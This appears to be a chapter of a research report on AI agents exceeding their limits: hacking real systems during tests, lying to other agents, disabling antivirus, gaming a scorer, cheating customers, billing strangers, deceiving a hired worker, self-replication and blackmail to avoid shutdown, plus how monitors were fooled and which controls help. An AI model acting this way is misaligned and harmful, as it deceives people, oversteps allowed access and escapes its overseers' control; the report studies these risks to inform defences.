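AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of an exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented people to argue for accepting it, but the project's human maintainer refused.

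Some agents also used GitHub, a public site for storing and sharing code, as a message board. One left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found these and used them. The Record reports that agents also shared credentials, and that one wrote rules asking the others not to use up a shared allowance of requests. The agents were running in separate sessions, and nobody had told them about each other. OpenAI's agents had done much the same on DSEWiki and in the package store, so the behaviour is not limited to one company's models.

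AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and it was detected by general security monitoring rather than by anyone watching the test.

Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). These figures are only a rough guide, because most of the actions came from a single agent's long effort and later agents built on what it had left behind.

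Part of the explanation is the same as for the Hugging Face attack. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its limits. But some agents exceeded their limits even when they had everything they needed. Fixing impossible tasks should therefore reduce this behaviour, but will not eliminate it.

### How able the models are

Break-ins that exploit weak passwords reveal little about the limits of a model's hacking ability. AISI measures those limits with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps. In April, an Anthropic model became the first to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a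 later version of the model also solved Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weakness for the model to find, but this one had stronger defences and no deliberate way in.

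| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

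GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 worth of computing, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Both models went beyond known tools. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". An agent paying for its own computing would not need much money to attempt such an attack.

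Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favoured the models: the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. In the terms of the earlier calculation, AISI measured the chance of success, s, with the chance of capture, d, set to zero. Real defenders would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical attack. That is plenty of time for an alert team, but Hugging Face's attackers took control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

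The setup error makes it hard to tell how the models would have done from the intended starting point. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed every time, the error cannot easily explain the gap between generations.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on challenges that involve real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A model can therefore get perfect scores on one simulated network and still have clear limits elsewhere.

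AISI considers its results for both Astra models consistent with "Critical", OpenAI's top rating for the danger a model could pose. A model qualifies for this rating if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

### Whether they would do it unasked

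Cyber ranges measure only ability. AISI told the models to break in, so their success doesn't show whether they would attack a network without being asked. To study inclination, researchers have to give an agent some other task and see what it does.

In *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, Irregular built a working computer network for a fictional company, MegaCorp, and gave AI agents routine office jobs there. The agents ran on commercially available models, and their instructions did not tell them to attack anything.

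In one scenario, a user asked for the name of the company's next chief executive, which was in a document that the user's agents could not open. A lead agent directed a second agent, which did the searching. When the searching agent reported that only administrators could read the document, the lead agent told it to try again, falsely claiming that the board of directors was furious and that there was an emergency. The searching agent then studied the software behind the company's internal wiki, found a flaw and used it to pose as an administrator. It gave the answer as though it had done ordinary research.

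An attacker asked another agent, which looked after a backup server, to download a file containing malware. The server's antivirus program blocked the file. The agent usually gave up, but in some runs it persisted, and in one it disabled the protection and completed the download. This case was partly misuse, although the attacker had not told the agent to disable anything. In other runs, agents hid company secrets inside other material to get them past a leak-prevention system.

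Irregular identifies four things that seemed to contribute: freedom to run any command, instructions that stress urgency or initiative, obstacles such as "access denied" messages, and pairs of agents that push each other on. It describes its instructions as consistent with established practice, but some were rather forceful. Irregular told the lead agent not to take no for an answer and the backup agent not to accept errors "for any reason". The experiments are good evidence that an office agent can turn to hacking without anyone suggesting it, but they don't show how often this happens to agents with calmer instructions. Irregular also sells security services, so it has an interest in the problem being serious.

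Anthropic tried to measure inclination more systematically by rebuilding parts of the real incidents as tests. One was a faulty exercise that an agent could complete only by going outside its limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This suggests that inclination need not rise with ability. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so it is unclear what they would do on a real network.

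Training appears to be one source of the inclination to hack. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes deliberately training a model on 80 exercises that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. Because the experiment changed only the training, it is stronger evidence about causes than the incidents are. But another AI model simulated all the results of the tested model's actions, so the experiment does not show how the tested model would behave in a live environment.

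Sources disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra combines great ability with a worrying tendency to overstep its tasks. OpenAI says it respects the boundaries of a task better than its predecessor did, but Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that independent tests found it exceeding its scope. OpenAI also says that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is reassuring about misuse, but less relevant to an agent that starts hacking on its own, because there is no request to refuse.

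### What would have stopped them

Least privilege would have helped at MegaCorp, where the searching agent could run any code it liked and browse the internet, although its job was only to look things up and summarise them. With only a search tool for the wiki, it could not have carried out the same attack. Anthropic has applied the same principle to its own systems by reducing the number of people and programs with standing access to the most sensitive ones. Least privilege would not have been enough at the gym, where the agent's job required permission to change bookings.

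Short-lived credentials limit the damage when someone leaves a key exposed. A key that expires after an hour would probably have been useless by the time OpenAI's agents found it in a public dataset. Short expiry gives less protection against an agent that steals a working key and uses it immediately, as Mythos 5 could have done with the credentials from the security company's scanner.

Isolation would have prevented the Anthropic and Meta break-ins if someone had tested it, but everyone involved thought the sandboxes were sealed. Anthropic now asks its partners to test the sandbox before every evaluation by letting the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. It also asks them to confirm that the exercise has a legitimate solution, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remain clear if the sandbox leaks.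 The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and can mislead the model about everything else it finds.

AISI would have learned little from such a check, because it had opened the connection itself. It needed controls on which sites the agents could reach and what they could do there, and is now adding them to its ranges. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler makes a similar point, warning that anyone who lumps the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases together will choose the wrong remedy.

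Patching, or installing fixes for software flaws, has become more urgent. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This should help against human attackers who use AI, whose activity has risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" in these attacks. But patching does not strengthen weak passwords or fix flaws that only the attacker has found.

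Defenders can use AI to find such flaws first. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. The gain may last, since later attackers cannot use a repaired flaw. But each published repair may also show attackers what to look for on machines whose owners have not yet installed it.

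An alert defender can stop an attack that gets past everything else. AISI's team needed only an hour once it noticed something wrong, and the maintainer who rejected the malicious code needed no special technology. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people's vigilance. Automatic defences are faster but can still be too slow, as they were for the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package.

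AI monitors could watch continuously, and Anthropic has built one that blocks suspicious actions before they take effect. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of its own incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed agents' reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the agent's argument that it was in a simulation. A monitor that judges an agent by its actions rather than its explanations should be harder to fool this way.

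David Chismon of the NCSC argues that AI currently favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake loses little and can try again. But a defender's agent that wrongly cuts off part of a hospital's network may do as much harm as an intruder, so defenders have good reason to be cautious about letting one act without human approval, even though approval takes time.

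## Money and computing power: how an AI could pay its way

Bribes, hired helpers and rented servers all cost money. An AI that could pay would find the other routes easier, and sometimes wouldn't need them, since many companies sell computing power to anyone with a working card. In its attempt to use PyPI, Claude Mythos 5 had no money for a phone number, so it looked for a free email service.

Computing power is the one expense that an AI outside its developer's control cannot avoid, because it needs a computer to run. It could pay a company for each request it sends to a model the company runs, but the company could close its account at any time. Or it could run its own copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on machines it had rented or taken over. No AI company could then switch it off, but it might need a lot of hardware. In an online debate among AI safety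 researchers, one participant guessed that a very capable model might fill 5 terabytes even when compressed, and would need 8 to 12 servers with eight top-end chips each. Much smaller models can run on a single chip.

### Entrusted, earned and stolen money

The easiest money for an agent to spend is money someone has entrusted to it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a study of more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let an agent move money or make trades itself, rather than only read data. By late 2026, companies were also selling personal agents that could buy things through accounts their users had connected.

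An agent in this position does not have to prove who it is, because its user has already done so. If it buys something the user did not want, the bank sees an ordinary purchase from a genuine customer. The main limits on its spending are the account balance and whether the user reads the statements.

Earning money is harder than stealing it but attracts less suspicion, because a customer has agreed to pay, whereas a theft victim may complain. In the incidents described so far, agents took credentials and the use of other people's computers, but not money. Taking over a computer avoids paying for computing power, as OpenAI's agents did when they used another company's unprotected program as a base.

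One case from METR's 2026 study of AI companies does not fit neatly into any of these categories. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a problem with the help of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The testers gave Claude a password for an account that had run out of credit. Claude noted that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, but also that the scorer checked only the output. It then searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that instead.

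The model knowingly replaced the resource its testers had chosen with one it had found for itself, when it could have reported that the account was empty. Nobody told it to do this, and it stole nothing. Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours account, thinks shortages like this are the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. Models usually have a fixed allowance of computing power, in tests and in ordinary use, and their training rewards them for appearing to finish the task. This motive is more modest than those in takeover stories, and more believable for current models.

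### Tests of the separate skills

Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure whether an AI could support itself. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined an ability called autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI has this ability to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and change its approach when a plan fails. The definition does not require that the AI can escape from its developer, because someone might leak or steal its weights.

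The METR researchers set 12 tasks that they considered easier than replicating in the real world. The simplest was to find a password among the files on a computer. Others were to create a Bitcoin wallet that could send and receive payments, and to install a freely available language model on a rented server. The researchers tested four agents on the tasks, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude.

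The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many steps, but could not recover when something went wrong. They also often failed to open accounts with services such as email, so the researchers gave them ready-made accounts for most tasks. When a model refused to do something unethical, a person rewrote the refusal so the model would continue, because the study measured ability, not willingness. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but did not extend that conclusion to the next generation of models.

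The UK AI Security Institute later built a larger set of tests called RepliBench. Its 20 groups of tasks cover getting resources, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the know-your-customer identity checks that financial services require. When the institute introduced RepliBench in spring 2025, models could rent cloud servers but struggled with the identity checks.

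On 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute found that the leading models were best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a machine and keeping their access to it. Getting money includes passing identity checks, and models with a good average in that area may still have failed some of them.

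Some published scores are also less impressive than they look. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups. That score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeded 7 percent of the time would score about 52 percent, since 1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52. Ten attempts may be realistic for opening an email account, but a bank that has caught a customer using false details is unlikely to allow nine more attempts.

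RepliBench also tests each skill separately and in simplified conditions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model with a perfect score might still be unable to replicate itself in the real world, and might not try to.

Air and colleagues, working with the research group Palisade, tested several of the later steps together. They told agents to break into a practice machine and install a working AI model on it, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16 percent and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent of its runs.

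These commercial models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a freely available model called Qwen. Some versions of Qwen could copy themselves, and the best succeeded in 33 percent of runs. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single instruction to an agent in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India, all in 2 hours 41 minutes.

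A year earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had found that installing a model on a new machine was one of AI's weak points, so this is a large improvement. An AI that could do it outside a test might not need money. But the researchers had given every target an easy flaw, no defences and the expensive chips that a language model needs, which helped most. A real owner of such chips would probably notice someone else using them, and the experiment did not test whether a copy could survive being noticed.

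### Agents in business

Earning money honestly has proved hard for an AI. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office, and the shop lost a few hundred dollars. Claude turned down $100 for six cans of a soft drink that it could have bought for $15. Newer models should do better, and they already do in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has models run an imaginary vending machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200.

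Some of the simulated profit came from bad behaviour. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". The model had been instructed to maximise its profits, and it cheated the customer without being told to.

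Real customers have been much harder to find. METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days on the internet, and told it to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing, according to 80,000 Hours. In July 2026 Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents with real money, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an existing phone app, a bank account and a payment card. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the app went from 61 users to 66 in 24 hours, with no new revenue.

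The same group then gave seven models $300 each, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours. Their only instruction was to make as much money as they could. Together, the models attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The only payment any of them received was $5 that an agent running on Grok 4.5 paid itself.

More worryingly, two agents turned from selling to billing strangers for work they had not ordered. One, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered to check people's software for faults. It sent so many unrequested emails that it reached its provider's limit, so it paid for a second email service, which soon blocked it too. It then realised that it could still reach people through the payment company Stripe, which emails an invoice to whoever owes the money. It sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350. The agent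 considered whether this was too aggressive, and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". The other agent, running on Grok, did the same on a smaller scale. The experimenters stopped both agents once they noticed, and cancelled every invoice.

The agents had no instructions for or against billing people for nothing. The invoices might have worked. The seven agents cost about $2,800 in model usage and $360 in other spending, or about $450 each. The Qwen agent's average invoice was for $247, so two recipients who paid without checking could have covered a typical agent's three days. People who pay through Stripe can dispute a charge, so an agent might have had to return the money, but it could have spent it by then.

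Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, is the newest test of this kind. Three of the strongest public models each started five real businesses, with ideas ranging from funeral programmes to pictures of Santa. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money.

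| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. This is striking, given that the model can break into AISI's hardest practice network in about 15 hours and its close relative leads the vending machine simulation. A likely reason is that the simulation provides customers, whereas an AI starting a new website has to find them.

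These results do not prove that AI cannot earn money. Most people who start a business would also make a loss in the first three days, and these agents lacked the advantages of a reputation, contacts or a few months to spare. *An AI agent tried to make money online for a day*, an informal account published by EmaadS and written by Claude Opus 4.8, describes a search for honest paid work. The agent concluded that "the gate is never the work, it's the trust". Most sites required an identity check, a login tied to a real person, or an account to receive payment. This account covers only one agent's day, but it fits the larger tests, where the models could make products but could not get anyone to buy them.

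This barrier is also weaker than it seems. An agent that already works for a verified person or company has a login and a bank account to use, and one willing to steal does not need customers. No one has run the equivalent test for theft, since researchers would have to let an AI rob real people.

### Rogue replication

In 2024, METR described the larger danger, which it called rogue replication, in which an AI gets outside human control, acquires money and computing power, uses them to run more copies of itself, and resists attempts to shut the copies down. METR found no decisive barrier to this, but gave it a lower priority than some other dangers.

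The online debate mentioned earlier gives some reasons to do so. One participant thought that buying servers and the like was a low bar, and that the more plausible disasters involved expert or superhuman hacking. The participant also pointed out that rogue copies would have far fewer chips than the AI companies, so they would need to improve themselves very quickly to keep up with each new generation of models. The other side largely accepted this, but replied that it assumes the companies keep advancing. If governments slowed AI development, rogue copies would not have to obey and could catch up. A second reply was that the ability to replicate is a useful warning threshold even if replication is not the main danger, because an AI that cannot replicate probably cannot do much worse on its own.

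AI companies have also come to treat autonomous replication as less urgent. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously. A 2024 revision reduced this to a checkpoint, and a 2026 revision removed replication from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication into a research category that does not affect whether it releases a model.

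METR seems to have gone the other way. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR named rogue replication as one of the two dangers it focuses on, along with AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. It still judged rogue replication very unlikely within the next six months. An AI would have to keep its resources while fraud investigators and police tried to find it, which would take far more reliability than a programming test does. METR noted that agents able to solve difficult coding tasks had also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

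That forecast only covered the period up to May 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. Some of its reasoning has held up better than the rest. The business tests of late 2026 suggest that agents still do poorly when success depends on dealing with the public. But breaking into a machine and copying a model onto it have both become much smaller obstacles. An AI that tried to replicate today would probably struggle most with earning money honestly and staying unnoticed.

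Whether any AI would try is a separate question. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of a model attempting to replicate without prompting. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested attempted it when researchers put them under pressure and gave them access to suitable machines. These findings can both be true, because the researchers in the experiment had set up a situation in which replicating was useful.

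### Whether to block the theft or the purchase

If an AI stole money and then paid for computing power like any other customer, defenders could try to stop either the theft or the purchase. Participants in the online debate disagreed about which would be easier. One thought the crimes would be hard to prevent but "the 'paying for compute' part is relatively easy to stop". Online fraud can come from anywhere and has millions of possible victims, whereas powerful chips are expensive physical objects that relatively few companies own.

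Others doubted this. One said that many powerful chips were already in private hands around the world, untracked, and that many sellers asked almost nothing about the buyer. The week before, another had rented three servers with eight chips each without any identity check. If some countries imposed strict rules, others might keep loose ones to attract business.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The first participant argued that a bigger operation is easier to find and shut down. The main opponent agreed that the world could keep rogue AIs away from most of the chip supply, and claimed only that it would be hard to cut them off completely. Checks on buyers may therefore work better for keeping a rogue AI small than for making sure that none exists. The sceptics have the better case when an AI wants only a foothold, because a single rented server is a very small share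 of the market, but the first participant's argument is stronger when an AI needs thousands of copies.

Neither position fully addresses machines that an AI takes over without paying. Stricter rules for buyers might even make such takeovers more attractive.

### Limits, approvals and identity checks

A spending limit is the simplest control. The owner puts a small sum in a separate account or on a prepaid card, and the agent cannot spend more than that. Both business-testing groups did this, and their losses stayed within the limits. But the limits applied only to money going out, so an agent with $300 was still able to demand $12,350 from strangers. An owner who wants to limit the harm an agent can do also needs to restrict invoices, loans and anything else that creates a debt for someone.

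Human approval can cover those cases. The owner could let an agent make small, routine purchases but have it ask before it pays a new recipient, opens an account or sends a bill. Asking first would probably have stopped the invoices. But, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned, people who must approve everything may stop checking. It makes sense to require approval only for unusual payments and to limit the total that an agent can spend without it.

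Banks and payment companies run their own checks for patterns that suggest fraud, and money-laundering laws generally oblige banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. These controls apply whether the suspect is a person or a program. They are one reason to doubt that an AI could quickly turn a theft into a steady income. They are weakest when an AI misuses an account that a customer has entrusted to it, because the customer and the card are genuine even though the customer did not intend the payment.

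Each company also sees only its own part of the agent's behaviour. Two email companies limited or blocked the Qwen agent for sending too many messages, but it still reached people through Stripe. The recipients were the first to object to the whole scheme, and their complaints led the experimenters to stop the run.

Cloud providers could run know-your-customer checks before selling computing power, as banks do for their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. A proposed rule isn't binding until the department makes it final, and even a final rule would not cover providers in other countries. It would also do little to stop an AI that had a willing human to sign the contract. An AI using forged documents might also pass, though the provider would have a chance to spot them.

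Identity checks are of little use against an AI that is still inside the company that built it, or inside a customer's business, because the account there belongs to a verified organisation. METR's 2026 study concluded that agents inside AI companies could already take about as much computing power as the employee they were working for. The best safeguard in that setting may be to check the bills. Computing power always costs someone money, so a company that knows what each of its agents should be spending can investigate any charge no one can explain.

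## Bribery and other ways of getting people to help

An AI with money could spend it on people as well as servers. People can do things that software can't easily, such as passing an identity check or collecting a parcel. Some people also have access that isn't for sale, and an AI could use that access only by getting them to misuse a position of trust.

### What counts as a bribe

Bribery, as defined earlier, means offering someone a benefit to breach a duty they owe to others. The benefit is often money, but a promised job or a favour also counts. The duty usually comes with a position, such as an employee's duty to protect the company's passwords. The offer is still bribery if the employee refuses it. Some legal definitions cover only public officials, but this broader one fits the question of how an AI might gain access.

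Hiring, like bribery, offers someone a benefit, but for work that doesn't breach a duty. Persuasion changes a person's mind with arguments or appeals and offers nothing in return. Someone who is deceived may breach a duty without realising it. A blackmailer threatens to make the victim worse off, usually by revealing a secret, instead of offering a benefit. These methods can mix. For example, someone who has taken a bribe can then be blackmailed with the threat of revealing it.

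An AI that pays someone $20 to photograph a shop window is hiring them, even if they don't know that the client is an AI, because taking the photograph breaches no duty. The AI's silence about what it is may be deceptive, particularly if the worker asks, but it doesn't make the payment a bribe. Neither does a harmful purpose, although the harm could then be greater than that of many bribes.

An AI that offers an employee $20 for a work password is offering a bribe, even if the employee doesn't know the offer comes from an AI. If the AI falsely claimed that the company had approved the payment, the employee might share the password in good faith. That would be closer to impersonation, because the AI would be exploiting the employee's trust rather than their willingness to betray the company.

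The definition of bribery is less clear for duties that people barely notice. Someone paid a few dollars to open an online account for a stranger usually breaks the website's terms of use. Calling this a betrayal of trust seems a stretch, so "hiring someone to break a rule" is probably a better description, though the website's owner may still be the victim of fraud.

### Why an AI might recruit people, and why it might fail

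The idea is older than today's language models. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes an agent that manipulates a human gatekeeper into giving it more freedom, and traces the worry to work by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2002 and by Armstrong and colleagues in 2012. An AI could persuade the gatekeeper with an argument, but promising to make the gatekeeper rich would be bribery, because the gatekeeper has a duty to keep the AI confined.

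80,000 Hours lists several ways an AI could gain influence over people, including paying them, threatening them, and promising them future wealth, power or happiness, truthfully or falsely. Even an AI with no money could offer a bribe by making a false promise.

Bribery is a concern mainly because an AI could approach many people at once, though any of them might report it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of employees would accept a bribe, 4 percent would report it, and the rest would ignore it. If an AI approached them one at a time and the first report ended the scheme, it would have a 20 percent chance of finding a willing employee first, by the formula given earlier. If it approached 100 people at once, there would be about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one would accept and about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.96^100) that at least one would report it. Both would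 probably happen, and the outcome would then depend on whether anyone connected the report with the other 99 offers before the willing employee did any damage.

An AI that wants something specific has far fewer people to choose from. If only five employees can open a system, the chance that at least one accepts a bribe falls to about 5 percent, while the chance that someone reports the offer is still about 18 percent. A bribed employee might also take the money and do nothing, and the AI could not easily go to the police. But an employee who goes through with it has a strong reason to keep quiet, unlike a hired worker with nothing to hide.

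### Hiring people

The best-known test of an AI hiring someone is the GPT-4 test mentioned earlier, conducted before the model's release in 2023. The log in *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals (now METR), shows that the testers told GPT-4 to hire a human, although people often retell the story as though the model came up with the idea itself. The testers gave it a false name, a debit card with $250 on it, and an account on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit. They asked it to pay someone to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 could not yet browse the web, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what appeared on the screen.

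GPT-4 offered $20, and the worker opened the account within minutes of receiving the details. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it faced another CAPTCHA and decided to have a copy of itself solve it. The researcher replaced this unpromising idea with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, but the website required a second, and the worker asked half-jokingly whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip. By then the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

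This was deceptive hiring rather than bribery. It is fair evidence that an AI could get a stranger's help for about $30, and that asking the client directly does not protect a worker. But the testers supplied the plan, the money and, at one point, the next idea, so it is weak evidence of initiative. The model came up with the lie about its eyesight itself, although the testers had already given it a false name to use.

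The RentAHuman marketplace opened in February 2026 and lets software post jobs without a person filling in a web page. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) found that 99 of the 303 jobs visible on 20 February had come through channels built for software. One account posted 20 jobs with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which is fast for a person, though a person could have written a program to do it. Another account, named after a coding assistant, posted seven software and design jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the assistant may have been outsourcing parts of its work without its user's knowledge, though they can't rule out a human behind the account.

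YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, instead counted using the platform's own labels for clients. At the end of May, 72 of 779 tasks had a label indicating an agent or bot, and they came from only 20 names. These labels are not reliable either, since in February the platform had labelled all 99 of the software-posted jobs as coming from a human.

A legal commentator in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) argues that the law isn't ready for RentAHuman, and rejects The Decoder's suspicion that the platform is a joke. But there is far more labour on offer than work. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, yet YeckehZaare's searches in May found fewer than 1,000 job listings, more than half of them already cancelled. Two rival marketplaces were almost empty. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026),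 the reporter earned nothing. One of the two researchers in the February study completed a small job as a test and never got paid.

Some of the February listings were plainly dishonest. Eight were for opening accounts in bulk, and four were for posing as another person, for example in job interviews. This work involved strangers deceiving third parties rather than employees betraying an employer. The marketplace therefore shows that an agent can easily advertise for human help, but it provides little evidence about how often agents get that help, and even less about bribery.

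### Blackmail

An AI needs no money to blackmail someone if it already knows something that person wants to hide. In 2025, Anthropic published tests of what it called agentic misalignment, in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas. In the most famous one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and some models did.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a later version of this test. The model has up to 22 turns to list, read and send emails in an inbox that always contains the same 11 messages. By default, it has no assigned goal. A specially trained version of Alibaba's Qwen model blackmailed someone in 13 of 120 runs (11 percent). Other models have resorted to blackmail much more often. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 65 percent for one experimental Anthropic model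 before further training.

Critics can reasonably object that the scenario is contrived. A model with only 11 emails to read can hardly miss the blackmail material, and it might think the situation is fictional. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers".

Kutasov and colleagues partly support the objection. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But this explanation is only partly reassuring, because a model playing the villain would still send threats to people if it had access to a real mailbox.

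In the Qwen experiment, researchers tested one form of the objection by telling the model that the mailbox was a live corporate account. The model resorted to blackmail in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where they put the statement in the prompt, compared with 13 of 120 without it. The statement made no clear difference, but this model already rarely suspected a test, so the result may not apply to models that often do.

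Later Claude models have done much better. Kutasov and colleagues started with a model that misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

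A low blackmail rate in tests can still be misleading. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios resembling the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the test-like scenarios.

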